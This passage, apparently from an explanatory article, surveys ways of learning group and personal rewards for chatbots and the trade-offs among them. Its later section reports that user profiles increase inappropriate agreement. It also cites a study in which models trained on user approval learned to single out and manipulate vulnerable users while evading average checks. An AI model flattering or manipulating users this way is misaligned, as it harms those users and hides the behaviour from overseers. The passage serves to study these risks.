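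In the worst case, GLHF guarantees every group the same distortion that the best single policy can guarantee for the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee can't be improved.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-off of six groups, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of the gain over Nash learning came from avoiding a policy that favoured the majority. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement, after seeing some of the data.

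### A personal reward from a few comparisons

People in the same group can still differ. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person a reward of their own without training a separate model for each. The reward of person h is

r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Here φ₁ to φ_d are features of the answer that are the same for everyone, and w₁ to w_d are the person's own weights. Suppose the features are brevity and warnings, and the short medicine answer scores (1, 0) while the long one scores (0, 1). Someone with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 prefers the short answer with probability σ(1) = 73%. Someone with the weights swapped prefers the long answer with the same probability.

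Training fits the features and the annotators' weights together, so the dataset must record which annotator made each comparison. Nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the features stay fixed and logistic regression finds only that user's weights.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with 120 simulated raters, whose choices depended on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. When the raters came in pairs with opposite tastes, an ordinary reward model predicted new users' choices no better than chance. With only ten comparisons from a new user, the feature model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o for two of three test users and roughly matched them for the third, even though their prompts included the same ten comparisons. When the raters mostly agreed, personal weights clearly helped only the user with the most unusual tastes.

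In another test, the simulated users cared about simple features such as length and the number of adjectives. After 30 comparisons, the feature model chose a better answer than the ordinary model for one of these users 66% of the time, excluding ties.

Real users make mistakes, so they would need more comparisons than these simulated users, who made none. If a person picks the wrong answer a fifth of the time, the average signal per comparison shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what it would be without mistakes. Reaching the same precision then takes about 1 / 0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many comparisons, or 28 instead of ten.

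*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows that learning the features also requires the original annotators to differ in ways that affect which answer is best, so demographic variety alone is not enough. If annotators of every age and nationality weighed brevity against warnings in the same way, their choices could not separate the two features.

### What response times add

The model in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) reads a handful of a new user's comparisons as input and predicts the user's next choice, without fitting any weights for that user. It works less well for people unlike those in its training data, because it is hard to tell from choices how strong a strong preference is. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and A's reward is higher by d, the average choice is tanh(d/2), which levels off near 1 as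 d grows.

Response times can supply the missing information. Sun and colleagues assume that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and does so faster when the gap is larger. The gap is then

d = ½ · (average choice / average response time)

| True gap | Average choice | Average response time | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.231 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.121 | 4 |
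| 8 | 0.999 | 0.062 | 8 |

Choices alone hardly distinguish a gap of 4 from one of 8, but the response time halves.

In a simulation, adding response times raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4% to 87.5%, but lowered it slightly for familiar ones. Sun and colleagues also used 42 people's real choices between foods. There, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

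Sun and colleagues prove only that a simplified transformer cannot adapt from choices alone, although they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. Logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough choices if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers than for snacks, because a long answer takes longer to read no matter how strongly the person feels about it.

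### Finding hidden groups without labels

Many datasets don't record who made each comparison. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, look for the groups' rewards anyway, using a procedure called lexicase selection:

1. Create a pool of random candidate rewards and put the recorded comparisons in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then test the survivors on the second, and so on. If no survivor agrees with a comparison, skip it.
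3. Save a candidate when only one is left or the comparisons run out.
4. Repeat with new random orders, make small random changes to the saved candidates, and start again with these as the pool.

In the 70–30 example, the smaller group provides the first comparison between the short and long answers in 30% of the random orders. In those orders, that comparison removes every candidate that scores the short answer higher, so the procedure has to skip later comparisons that favour the short answer. About 30% of the saved rewards therefore score the long answer higher.

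Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto optimal for the recorded comparisons, meaning no other policy satisfies all the comparisons it does and more. Noise makes some choices mistaken, and one of these can come first in the order, so a saved reward may represent an error instead of a group.

They repeated the test that Siththaranjan and colleagues had used for distributional preference learning, which has 187 pairs of harmful and safe answers. The average of the saved rewards was higher for the harmful answer in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a standard reward model. Using a cautious score instead of the average, the value that only 10% of the rewards fall below, lowered this to 15.0%. The best distributional model had reached 13.4%, only three pairs fewer.

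### Matching how often people disagree

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't try to recover the true groups of annotators, because comparisons that don't record who made them can't identify those groups. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer a long answer to a short one, and 30% prefer a formal answer to a casual one. The percentages would be the same whether these were the same people or two separate groups.

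They instead look for a set of weighted rewards that is pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the rewards that rank A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. Two rewards with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can do this for the short and long answers.

A small set of rewards can approximate how a population's preferences are split. Suppose a developer could pick k annotators at random and give each one's reward equal weight. If a share p of people prefer A, the expected squared error in estimating that share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, the typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore at most 10 percentage points.

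Developers can't observe those rewards, so the paper's method trains them one at a time. It fits the first to the recorded shares and each later one to the remaining error, recalculating the weights after each step. On four datasets, two to four rewards were enough to match people's choices better than any single ranking could. This is a weak comparison, because a single ranking in effect predicts that everyone agrees. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70–30 split. The set's advantage is that each reward in it represents a consistent point of view that a developer can train a policy on.

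A set of rewards can also reproduce some cycles. Three equally weighted rewards, one for each person's ranking, match the two-thirds majorities in the balanced cycle of medicine answers. But any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three percentages can't total more than 200%. A cycle in which every majority is 80% would total 240%, so no set of rewards can match it. A personal reward also can't record that its owner finds two answers incomparable.

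### The case for a single reward

Some outputs, such as a clinic's leaflet or a reply in a group chat, are the same for every reader, so keeping separate rewards doesn't remove the need to choose between readers' preferences.

Separate rewards also add little when people mostly agree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of personalising rewards on three datasets. In one, where people judged summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched each annotator's own 81 to 87% of the time. In another, with simulated users, the match ranged from 33% to 93%, so the majority's choice was wrong for one user about two thirds of the time.

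Some limits should be the same for all users. Someone who likes being told that a dangerous dose is safe should not get a reward that favours such answers. Dong and colleagues found that personalisation lowered reward models' scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Barreto and colleagues suggest restricting the features or the personal weights. A developer could, for example, fix the weight on accuracy for everyone and let only the weights on length and tone vary.

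Personal data are also sparse and private. Most users won't compare dozens of answers, and a record of the medical answers someone preferred could reveal an illness. In the feature model, a user's own device could fit their weights, so the company would have to collect less data.

### Can a personal reward favour flattery?

Suppose a user mistakenly believes that a medicine is harmless. One answer corrects the mistake and another agrees with it. The reward has two features, accuracy and agreement with the user. If the user's past choices imply a weight of 1 on accuracy and 2 on agreement, a reward fitted to that user gives the correction 1 and the agreeing answer 2. If the average weight on agreement across all users is 0.2, a shared reward scores the correction higher.

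Pooled data seem to favour agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human judgements. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this was appropriate, because the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, however, the difference was 23.4 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values. These are averages over many people, so some individuals may reward agreement much more.

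Personal information can also make chatbots more agreeable. The same researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular invented user and meant to elicit agreement. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Using another user's profile had little effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, although information about the user didn't have this effect on GPT 5.1.

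Both studies put the personal information in the prompt rather than fitting a reward to one person's choices and training a chatbot on it, so they provide only indirect evidence about personal rewards. Williams and Carroll (2024) came closer in an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A check of average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

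A chatbot might also change what people want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalized rewards but accepts that such systems could gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions. New comparisons from the same users would not reveal this change, because by then they would prefer what the system had taught them to.

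### The choice that remains

A developer with several rewards must still decide what each user sees. Halpern and colleagues describe three options. The chatbot can show a range of answers or combine them into one, it can use the reward that best fits a preference the user has stated, or it can pick a reward at random according to the weights.

When 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a longer one, showing both makes everyone read more, and combining them still requires deciding how much of each to include. Letting users state a preference works for those who know what to ask for. Picking at random with 70–30 odds gives users their favourite 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% if everyone gets the short answer, but the smaller group gets its favourite 30% of the time instead of never.

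Someone also has to choose the weights and groups. If 70% of the annotators want short answers but only half of the users do, even a perfectly calibrated set of rewards will favour short answers too often. GLHF protects only groups named in advance, so people who share an unusual preference but no listed characteristic get no guarantee of their own.

New users need a default until the chatbot has learned what they want. If it starts from the average reward, the 70% who want a short answer get one immediately, while the other 30% first have to compare answers so that the chatbot can learn they want something different. Someone in that 30% who asks about medicines only once will never make enough comparisons for it to learn this.
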